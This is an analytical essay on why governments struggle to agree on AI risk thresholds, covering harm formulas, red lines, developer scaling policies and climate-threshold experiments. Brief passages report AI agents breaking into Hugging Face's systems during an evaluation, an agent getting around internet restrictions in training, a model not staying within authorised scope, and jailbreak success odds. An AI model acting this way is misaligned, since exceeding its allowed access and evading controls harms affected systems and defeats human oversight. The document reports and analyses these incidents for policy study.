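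Under the Seoul commitments, companies were meant to explain how they chose their thresholds. Anterola and colleagues find little justification for those thresholds in what the companies published, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that OpenAI did not explain how it defined its own.

Anterola and colleagues call the companies' situation a coordination problem, because one company's precautions achieve less if its competitors take none. They also point out that if one company adopts a weaker threshold, others come under pressure to match it. That pressure makes the situation closer to a collaboration problem, in the sense used here.

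Their solution is to express every cyber threshold as expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year ($N$) by the chance that an attempt succeeds ($P$) and the harm from each success ($h$):

$$E[H]=N\times P\times h$$

The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it. Suppose that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at a certain fraud, that 1% succeed, and that each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If a new AI model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, it becomes

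$$15{,}000\times0.015\times\$1\text{ million}=\$225\text{ million}$$

The model has added $125 million a year. Anterola and colleagues then multiply this by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The number is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers, less than 1 if only trusted customers can, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

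Suppose A and B agree on all of this, and also agree to restrict any model that adds more than $200 million of harm a year. The developer wants to make the model freely downloadable. A thinks this would triple the harm to $375 million and calls for a restriction. B thinks it would multiply the harm by 1.5, to $187.5 million, and sees no breach. The governments share a measure, a formula and a threshold, and disagree only about the multiplier for release conditions, where Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weakest.

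Small errors in measuring the success rate can also double the estimated harm. An attacker usually has to complete several stages in a row, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If a model has a 70% chance of completing each of five stages, the attack succeeds about 17% of the time. If testers are unsure whether the true figure for each stage is 65% or 75%, the attack's chance of success could be anywhere from about 12% to 24%.

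The choice of baseline matters too. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A floor that limited a model to adding 1% would allow $5 billion of harm, or between $1 billion and $10 billion across that interval. Americans reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. A government that used reported losses as its baseline would get a far stricter limit from the same percentage.

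Expected harm is also hard to reconcile with the American state laws. California's law counts damage from a single incident, while Anterola and colleagues add up harm over a year. A model that led to 2,000 extra frauds of $1 million each would cause $2 billion in damage, but no single fraud would come near the $1 billion threshold.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their cyber numbers are illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose a floor for biological weapons. They got further with AI systems that automate AI research. There they gave up estimating harm and proposed measuring the usual rate of AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. They report that this approach already covers the wording of all three companies. It works partly because it avoids the question of acceptable risk, though someone would still have to decide how large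 a break in the trend is too large.

### Red lines and treaties

A red line might be easier to agree on than a number, because it forbids something outright. Western and Chinese scientists proposed five red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. Under the proposal, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its makers or regulators about whether it could do these things.

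In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

The scientists' list shows that researchers from rival countries can agree on what to forbid, but most of the measuring still has to be done. A and B could both forbid systems that "substantially" help with weapons design, and B could still decide that a model which saves a weapons programme two months doesn't qualify. The word "unduly" has the same problem. The line on self-copying is clearer, since a system has either copied itself or not, but a government that wants the copies could get around the ban by having someone approve them.

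Proposals for treaties have tended to use compute instead, and they show that people using the same unit can still choose very different thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several. One would have a joint international laboratory develop all models above $10^{23}$ operations, and another would have a multinational consortium develop those above $10^{24}$. A third would create a joint laboratory for models above a "tolerable" level of risk, but gives no number. The lowest of these thresholds is 100 times below the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. A model just above it would not trigger the EU's extra duties for systemic risk through compute alone, but under the proposed treaty the international laboratory would have to develop it.

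The review ends by proposing a conditional treaty that would require strict oversight of development above a compute threshold, including audits of models, security and company governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. This cleverly avoids the need for an agreed risk level, because governments would only have to agree on who decides. But each government would be giving foreign officials the power to stop its own companies. The existing network has no such power, and its members haven't agreed whether an evaluation should include a theory of how harm would occur.

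A treaty that stopped development would also need a rule for starting again. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that companies' existing conditions for release are necessary but not sufficient, so a model that fails them should not be released, but passing them doesn't prove that it's safe. A treaty would need sufficient conditions, which are harder to write. To find out how much agreement exists, the paper suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and the best ways to address them. It predicts many contradictory answers at first, but expresses hope that views will converge as the dangers become more obvious. In July 2026, five months before the date set by the call for red lines, the paper still described efforts towards an international agreement as in "very early stages".

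### Was it defection?

The ministers at Seoul planned only to develop proposals, and a state can't meaningfully cheat on such a plan. The outcome therefore differed from what the theory of collaboration problems predicts, which is that states will break costly promises of restraint. The ministers may have avoided firmer promises because they expected others to break them, but governments that had simply lost interest would have done the same.

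Elections explain part of it. The UK, which co-hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, changed government in July 2024, and the US did in January 2025. The new American administration rescinded the executive order that contained the $10^{26}$ threshold. But the new British government's institute helped to organise the session on thresholds in Paris, and France, which did most to shift attention away from thresholds, had the same president throughout. France is home to Mistral AI, one of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments, so its government had a reason to avoid strict thresholds, though no source shows that it acted for that reason.

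Weak science explains the lack of shared thresholds better for some hazards than for others. If Anterola and colleagues couldn't find enough evidence for a biological threshold in 2026, ministers could hardly have been expected to produce one in the nine months after Seoul. The experts in the survey agreed that existing evaluations were too limited (1.21) and that nobody had reliable ways to estimate risk (1.23). Despite the same uncertainty, the EU adopted a compute threshold, so governments can choose a rough number when they want one. Uncertainty seems more likely to stop them from attaching an expensive consequence to that number.

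The responses that thresholds trigger don't show whether the main obstacle is scientific uncertainty or cost. The laws mostly start with inexpensive responses, such as reports and further tests. We would expect this if cost were the main obstacle, but also if governments were merely unsure where the danger began and wanted more information.

A few participants told Schuett and colleagues that they doubted thresholds were the right tool, and others thought that not every threshold should depend on the model. In a public consultation that accompanied the survey, 14 of the 45 participants pointed to the setting in which people use a system and how many users it has. The same model might be harmless when scheduling hospital appointments but dangerous with access to the hospital's network. A government that took this view could favour strict rules on AI and still see little point in negotiating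 over a score of 50.

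## What happens when a model crosses a threshold?

Suppose governments A and B agree that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 50 cyber tasks. They also agree that a developer in B has built a model that completes 60, and they know how much harm it would do. They might still disagree about what the developer must do next, because B would lose much more than A from stopping the model.

Suppose an ordinary release would cause $90 million of expected harm in each country over the next three months. Letting only trusted customers use the strongest cyber functions would reduce the harm to $18 million in each, and pausing the release for three months would reduce it to zero. Users in each country would lose $5 million of benefits under the restriction and $15 million under the pause. Country B would also lose $30 million of its developer's sales under the restriction and $150 million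 under the pause.

| Response | Total cost to A | Total cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | $90 million | $90 million |
| Restricted release | $18m + $5m = $23 million | $18m + $5m + $30m = $53 million |
| Three-month pause | $15 million | $15m + $150m = $165 million |

Both governments prefer a restricted release to an ordinary one, so both have a reason to accept the threshold. But A most wants a pause, while B would rather have no response than a pause.

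A would gain even more from the pause if a competing developer based there could keep working. B might then suspect that A cared more about market share than safety. The pause would also achieve less, because the protection B had made sacrifices for would end early if the competitor released an equally dangerous model after one month.

Users' losses are harder to count than sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a pause in AI delays a cure, patients in both countries suffer, but nobody can tell them which cure they missed.

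### How much of its lead does a leader lose?

The United States and China are the obvious real example of a leader and a follower. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If American developers stopped work for three months and Chinese developers continued at their usual pace, the lead would shrink to about four months.

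But Chinese developers may not be able to keep up that pace alone, since part of it comes from following the Americans. One way to follow them is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk relays an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put the Americans 13 months ahead. Distillation cuts that lead by about half.

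How much the leader loses by slowing down therefore depends on what it delays. Suppose American companies keep building models at the same speed but hold each one back for an extra six months. Customers would then compare older American models with current Chinese ones, and the seven-month lead they see could fall to one. But Chinese developers would also have to wait six more months for each American model they wanted to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, these effects could roughly cancel out.

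That argument is weaker if American companies stop distillation by other means. Anthropic says it has early evidence that its new safeguards have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If so, delaying a release would set followers back only a little, and the leader would bear more of the burden.

Limits on computing power have a different effect. Suppose each doubling of the American advantage in compute adds the same number of months to the lead, and American companies give up half of their compute. The ratio falls from 16 to 8, and the 13-month lead becomes

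$$13\times\frac{\log 8}{\log 16}=9.75\ \text{months}$$

American companies would lose only a quarter of the lead that compute gives them. But if distillation still offset 6.5 months of that lead, their actual lead would halve, from 6.5 months to 3.25. ChinaTalk similarly expects such limits to take away much of the American lead without ending it.

These estimates are rough, but they show why a leader might accept a delay in release but refuse a limit on training, even if the same threshold triggered both.

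### Anthropic and the "significant lead"

States have no shared AI threshold to enforce, so the best available evidence of how they would respond if a model crossed one is what developers do when their own models become dangerous. This evidence is only indirect, because a government can bind every developer in the country by law, whereas competing companies may need an antitrust exemption just to agree to slow down. Governments also worry more about elections and wars than about the lawsuits and investors that concern companies.

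Anthropic once publicly committed, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks below acceptable levels. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its safety procedures.

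Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, makes delay depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
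| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can contain the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Competitors are close, and at least one of them is careless | No promise to delay |

The policy doesn't list the situation in the last row, which arises when none of its other promises apply. Anthropic says it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", but it doesn't define "significant", and it decides for itself whether the condition holds.

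Anthropic still has a conditional commitment to pause, so PC Gamer's report that the commitment was gone is slightly too simple. The conditional version applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic's working definition describes as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its existing safeguards whatever competitors do.

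Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but it loosened its promise because it expected competitors to force the choice later. The change is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul to stop if it couldn't keep risks below its own thresholds.

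People disagree about how much the revision of Anthropic's policy changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who pushed for the revision writes that Anthropic could always rewrite its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A critic in the post's LessWrong discussion replies that the old policy was clearly presented as unconditional. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments.

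The critics' reading of the old summary is better, because the summary has no exception for competitors. But any company can rewrite a voluntary policy, so the old promise was never as firm as it sounded. The new one is weaker but easier to predict. B would face the same choice in an agreement with A. It could promise unconditional restraint and keep the right to withdraw, or promise restraint only while A complies. If B chose the second, A would know in advance what might release B from its promise.

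A clause of this kind can also fail when every developer intends to follow it. Suppose three developers are within two months of each other and each has copied Anthropic's policy. None has a significant lead, so the policy doesn't require any of them to delay on that ground. Each has to match the others' precautions only once it has strong evidence that all the others can contain the risk. If they keep their evidence secret, all three may carry on, even though each would have stopped if it had seen the others' evidence.

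The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still lists an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### Astra crosses OpenAI's highest threshold

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest threshold in its framework. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had done so.

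A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In expert tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

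Astra crossed the threshold, but OpenAI still released it that month. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, and the company judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It initially let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cyber work, with wider access for defenders to follow. Adequate safeguards can therefore make a Critical model acceptable, so Critical is not a red line in the sense used here.

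Under both frameworks, the developer decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. If Anthropic decides that its safeguards are not, its promise to delay depends on its competitors, whereas *Path to Astra* describes the safeguards for a Critical model as a requirement and mentions no exception based on competitors.

A and B could both accept OpenAI's classification and disagree about this response. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into harmful cyber work, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. B could point to the improvement. A could point to the 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse. If an attacker made five independent attempts with those odds, the chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once would be

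$$1-0.915^5\approx0.36$$

OpenAI backs up the model's refusals with filters and monitoring, which should lower the chance of a successful attack. Whether that chance is low enough depends partly on how good A's defences are and how much B would earn from the release.

Some of the precautions inconvenienced users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Software that uses Astra through OpenAI's programming interface can't ask a person to review a flagged action, so the task stops. Restricting access also delays help for defenders. If an organization runs old hospital software and none of its security teams are among the testers, the restriction protects it from some attackers but keeps its own teams from using the model to find the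 software's flaws.

### Developers that slowed down alone

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone in the second half of 2026, which a developer would never do if slowing down were purely a prisoners' dilemma.

OpenAI paused some of its training after an accident in July, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run of this training on hold, and restarted it on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it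 monitors.

OpenAI showed further restraint in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported another pause after an agent got around restrictions during training. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

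La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also introduced a trial rule that bars using a new model for research on its successor's capabilities until 14 days after training.

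Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to the post, Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. If that is right, Anthropic held back without a large lead and while a competitor was releasing models. The February clause on leads does not seem to require that much.

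The same post relays a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic had missed its schedule and then presented the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't easily tell a voluntary delay from an involuntary one. In October, Anthropic's investor prospectus did describe the postponement as a way to protect the model from theft, a month before Amodei presented it as part of a wider effort to slow down. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November, so it hadn't stopped competing.

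### Offers to slow down together

Some AI company employees called for mutual restraint in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which the writer Jasmine Sun places at the end of July in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. The letter is evidence of what those employees wanted, but they can't commit their companies to restraint.

Amodei's September essay separated what Anthropic would do alone from what required others. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, whatever its competitors did. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, and a global slowdown would require agreement with authoritarian governments. One would expect this division if companies give up less by letting outsiders measure risk than by limiting their own progress.

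Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the offer on evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the call, but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. ChinaTalk's figures suggest why a leader might prefer to continue research and withhold the results.

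In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the companies have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, have not given them everything an employee would see. Governments A and B faced the same temptation to withhold information when a full cyber test would have made them disclose their methods.

Critics question the motive behind the proposal. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls it a way of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic's self-imposed constraint becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that established companies can afford to comply with rules that would drive out new ones. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows that the rules would be bad for safety. They do make Amodei's support for regulation weaker evidence that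 Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices.

### Would they stop if everyone else did?

A developer in an assurance game would stop if it were sure the others would too, whereas one in a collaboration problem would continue even then. A developer that is cautious about lawsuits, customers or its own security may stop whatever the others do.

Caution best explains OpenAI's August pause. Suppose continuing with weak security gives a company a 5% chance of an accident that costs it $2 billion in damages and lost customers, an expected loss of $100 million. If a two-week pause costs $60 million and removes the danger, the company should pause even if no competitor does. But if fixing the problem took six months at the same weekly cost, the pause would cost $780 million, and the company would want its competitors to stop too.

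OpenAI paused briefly after its own accident and resumed once it had made the repairs it wanted. No published statement shows that liability drove the decision, but the company had an obvious interest in preventing a second break-in.

A company can also benefit immediately from a reputation for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in adopting the same practices. If this works as he claims, some safeguards can spread without any agreement, though it probably works better for practices that cost a company less than the recruits are worth to it.

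Caution doesn't explain why Anthropic made its promise to delay depend on competitors, or why it wants a longer waiting period for everyone than the one it adopted alone. La Nación reports that Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor, four to six times as long as Anthropic's own 14 days. In either a collaboration problem or an assurance game, a company might want the longer wait only if it applied to every company.

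The February policy looks more like an assurance game. Anthropic promises that once it has strong evidence that its competitors can contain the risk, it will match their precautions and delay if necessary. A company in a collaboration problem would want to exploit careful competitors instead of matching them. But such a company might still make the promise for publicity if it expected never to see evidence that strong. The policy would be much better evidence of an assurance game if competitors met the condition and Anthropic then delayed a profitable model.

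thezvi suggests a more direct test. He wants Amodei to state whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. In his November essay Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. A universal pause would answer that objection, but he also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. These objections would remain even if everyone stopped. Anthropic may therefore be in an assurance game over slowing down and have no interest at all in an indefinite pause.

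Governments have been less willing than companies to show restraint. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. It also describes a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a larger prize leaves less room for any agreement. In the earlier calculations for A and B, restraint was also hardest to sustain when it meant giving up a large lead.

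The Chinese reaction was also hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei had given it some grounds for this, since he insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported limits on chip exports to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A government that is behind would think a slowdown on those terms was meant to keep it there.

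ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, and might not need an agreement with China to do so. If B's government believed this about its own developer, it might accept a long release delay even if A promised nothing. But if it believed any delay would lose the market to a competitor, it might refuse to hold back a model it agreed was dangerous.

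## Would knowing where the danger begins make agreement easier?

Governments A and B would find restraint much easier if they knew that any model able to complete 50 cyber tasks would be disastrous for both, and that a model completing 49 would not. B would no longer want to be the only one selling a stronger model, because the release would ruin B too. Better science might then lead both governments to show restraint even where promises and penalties had failed.

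The economist Scott Barrett worked out this argument for climate change. In the usual economic model, each country's emission cuts help every country a little, and each would rather leave the cutting to others. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) adds a catastrophe that strikes every country unless total cuts reach a certain amount. He calls the point where it strikes a threshold, but "danger point" is clearer here because nobody chooses it, unlike the thresholds that regulators set.

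If countries know the danger point, and avoiding catastrophe is worth far more than the cuts cost, each wants to do its share as long as the others do theirs. This turns the prisoners' dilemma into a coordination problem. The countries could still end up with nobody cutting, since none can prevent the catastrophe alone, but a treaty can help them reach the better outcome.

Barrett shows how with a laboratory game that Milinski and colleagues designed. Six players had €40 each, and unless they contributed €120 between them, each had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. In Barrett's simplified version, a treaty asks every player for €20. If one player leaves the treaty, the other five contribute only €84 in total. The sixth can then pay the missing €36 and keep €4, or pay nothing and have a 10% chance of keeping €40. Either choice is worth €4 on average, compared with €20 for staying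 in the treaty.

In the actual experiment, only half of the ten groups reached €120. Barrett thinks the others failed mainly because players couldn't communicate. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar game in which players could propose a target for the group, and every group that knew the danger point succeeded.

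### 400 players and a €15 loss

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know the danger point. Their 400 participants played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four treatments. The experimenters gave each player €11 to buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive chips at €1 each. The cheap chips stood for ordinary emission cuts and the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip bought earned each player in the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost €15 from a separate fund of €20.

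Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Nothing bound them to either.

When the danger point is 150 chips, a group can reach it if everyone buys 15. Each player then spends €6, earns €7.50 and ends up with €12.50, up from €11. A player who buys only 14 saves €1 but loses €15.05, so nobody has a reason to buy fewer. If nobody buys anything, each player ends up €4 in debt to the separate fund.

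Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss when they knew the danger point. All ten avoided it when they knew the danger point but not how large the loss would be. In the other two treatments the danger point was uncertain, and no group avoided the loss.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss matters little because one missing chip still causes the whole loss. If the loss were equally likely to be €10 or €20, a player would still be foolish to risk it for €1. If the same holds for AI, A and B could disagree about how bad a disaster would be and still have the same reason to avoid it. They would only have to agree that a disaster would be far worse for each of them than restraint.

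### How precise does the science have to be?

The rules of the game determine how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. Suppose the danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range $w$ chips wide, and the group has already bought enough chips to reach the bottom of that range. One more chip reduces the chance of the €15 loss by $1/w$, and it also earns its buyer the usual €0.05. Buying an expensive chip is therefore worthwhile for the buyer only if

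$$0.05+\frac{15}{w}\ge 1$$

which gives

$$w\le\frac{15}{0.95}\approx15.8$$

Each of the nine other players benefits as much from a chip as its buyer does. In a range 100 chips wide, an expensive chip returns €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the group. The group should therefore keep buying until it is completely safe, but each player would rather let the others pay. When the range is wider than about 16 chips, the players again face a prisoners' dilemma.

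*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with ranges on both sides of the limit.

| Where the danger point could lie | Return to the buyer of an extra €1 chip | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Average chips per group | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
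| 150 | €15.05, if it is the chip that reaches 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |

Behaviour changed abruptly between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicts. The six groups that fell short with a range of 10 still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss, whereas every group with a range of 20 was certain to suffer it. The first and last rows reuse results from the 2012 experiment, so they don't independently confirm it.

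The players' pledges show that announcements can be a poor guide to what negotiators will do. Players facing the widest range pledged 15.8 chips on average, slightly more than the 14.7 pledged by players who knew the danger point, but they bought only 7.7. Players' questionnaire answers suggest a reason, which is that they used pledges mainly to signal their own plans when there was little uncertainty, and mainly to get others to contribute when there was more.

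The sixteen-chip limit rises with the size of the loss. If each player stood to lose €100 instead of €15, the limit would be about 105 chips, and a danger point known only to lie between 100 and 200 would still leave a coordination problem. A government that thinks an AI catastrophe would be enormous can therefore make do with much less precise science. Barrett discusses the economist Martin Weitzman's extreme version of this idea, in which the expected loss has no upper limit. Every country should then do all it can without waiting for the others, but few governments act as if they believe this about climate change or AI.

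Barrett doubted that science could help much with the climate. According to Climate Central, he thought uncertainty about the danger point would have to fall nearly to zero, and that it could never fall that far. The result for the range of 10 chips is a little more encouraging.

Uncertainty can sometimes increase cooperation. Dannenberg and colleagues cite work by McBride in which it could raise contributions when the benefit was valuable enough, and an experiment by Kotani and colleagues in which moderate uncertainty helped. A player who cares a lot about avoiding a loss may contribute more in case the danger point is higher than expected.

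### What if the warning comes late?

Governments probably won't know exactly where the danger begins when they start negotiating. They may learn more as models improve, but by then rivals may have distrusted each other for years. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether cooperation can recover when the information arrives halfway through.

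The 240 participants played in groups of six for ten rounds. Each had $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If the group's total fell short of the danger point, every player lost 90% of what they had left. In three of the four treatments, the danger point could initially be anywhere from $0 to $240. In two of these, an unexpected warning before round 6 narrowed the range.

| What players knew | Groups that contributed at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
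|---|---|---|
| The danger point was $120 | 90% | 90% |
| It was between $0 and $240 | 30% | 42% |
| The same, then between $84 and $156 | 40% | 38% |
| The same, then between $108 and $132 | 70% | 61% |

The second column compares all groups against $120, the middle of every range. The third takes account of the range that each group faced.

The wide warning achieved almost nothing. The narrow one looks useful, but with only ten groups per treatment, its improvement in success over no warning could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that it changed behaviour, because groups contributed significantly more in the last five rounds after receiving it.

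Even after the narrow warning, only two groups in ten reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety. An equal share of that was $22 per player, just $2 more than an equal share of $120. The incentives help explain why the other groups fell short. A player who has contributed almost $22 has about $18 left and stands to lose 90% of it, or $16.20. One more dollar lowers the chance of that loss by 1/24, so it is worth about $0.68 to the player who pays it. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that self-interested players would stop at about $125, leaving a 30% chance of disaster.

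The precision that cooperation needs depends on the stakes and the rules of the game, so the two experiments don't give scientists a percentage of uncertainty to aim for. Hurlstone and colleagues use the label "10%" both for their own narrow warning and for Barrett and Dannenberg's range of 145 to 155 chips. But Hurlstone's range extends 10% on either side of its middle, while Barrett and Dannenberg's extends only about 3%. The chip range that matches Hurlstone's in proportion is 135 to 165, and every group that faced it failed.

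Both experiments used small sums of money and players with equal wealth who could see exactly what the others had contributed. They are good evidence that the location of a danger point can change people's incentives, but much weaker evidence about how governments would respond.

### A number that stands out

A known danger point also gives everyone an obvious number to choose. Economists call such a number a focal point, an option that people settle on because it stands out and each expects the others to notice it too. When Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew that the danger point was 150, 83% proposed a target of exactly 150, and the obvious way to divide it among ten people was 15 chips each.

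The range of 145 to 155 had no such obvious choice. Complete safety required 155 chips, so half the players would have had to buy 15 and the other half 16, with no way to decide who paid more. The most common proposal was 160, which wastes five chips but gives everyone the same share. With the widest range, the most popular proposal attracted only 29% of the players.

A focal point can also lead people to the wrong number. Players who received Hurlstone and colleagues' narrow warning still tended to aim for $120, although this left a 50% chance of disaster. If scientists told A and B that the danger began between 45 and 55 tasks, the two governments might settle on 50 because it stands out, although the safe choice would be below 45.

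A shared protocol can help governments find a focal point even if nobody knows where the danger begins. A limit of fifty tasks stands out only if both governments count tasks the same way. But governments can still choose different round numbers, as the EU and California did with their compute thresholds. A round number also gives B no reason of its own to comply. If B's developer releases a model that completes 51 tasks and nothing terrible happens, B has made money. Knowing where the danger begins would give A and B a number to agree on and a reason to respect it.

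### From chips to models

In the chip game, disaster struck because the whole group had done too little. An AI developer might cause a disaster alone, which changes the calculation. Suppose each additional task a model can complete earns B $1 billion in sales. If B's developer passes the danger point, the disaster costs B $20 billion and A $30 billion.

If the danger point lies somewhere between 45 and 55 tasks, each extra task in that range adds 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. That costs B an average of $2 billion, more than the $1 billion it earns from the task, so B stops at 45 even if A has promised nothing. If the range runs from 30 to 70, each extra task adds only 2.5 points and costs B an average of $0.5 billion. B then keeps going, although each task costs the two countries together an average of $1.25 billion. B stops on its own only if the range is narrower than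 about 20 tasks, for the same reason that the players' limit was about 16 chips.

B would still need some assurance from A. If a developer in A were going to pass the danger point anyway, B would give up its sales without preventing the disaster.

All of this assumes that a danger point exists. For some AI risks it might, since a system that can copy itself to outside servers and resist shutdown is much harder to stop than one that can only copy itself. But a slightly better model probably helps criminals commit slightly more fraud, with no score at which the harm suddenly jumps. In the chip game, this gradual harm corresponds to the €0.05 that everyone earns from each chip, which is not enough to make anyone pay €1. More research on fraud would give A and B a better estimate of how quickly harm rises with capability, but they would still have to decide how much harm to accept.

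The odds are also less clear for AI than in most of these experiments. Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew that every point in the range was equally likely. Dannenberg and colleagues ran two treatments in which players didn't know the odds, and contributions were particularly low and erratic. In one of them, a student who didn't know the purpose arranged 50 balls on a sheet of paper, and the arrangement determined how likely each danger point was. A and B's situation is closer to these treatments, because nobody can give them reliable odds for where AI becomes dangerous.

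### Where a model stands and where danger begins

Players in the experiments always knew how many chips or dollars their group had contributed and were uncertain only about the danger point. Governments would be uncertain both about how capable a model is and about how capable it has to be to cause a disaster. Shared protocols reduce uncertainty about the model's capability, but the players faced no comparable uncertainty.

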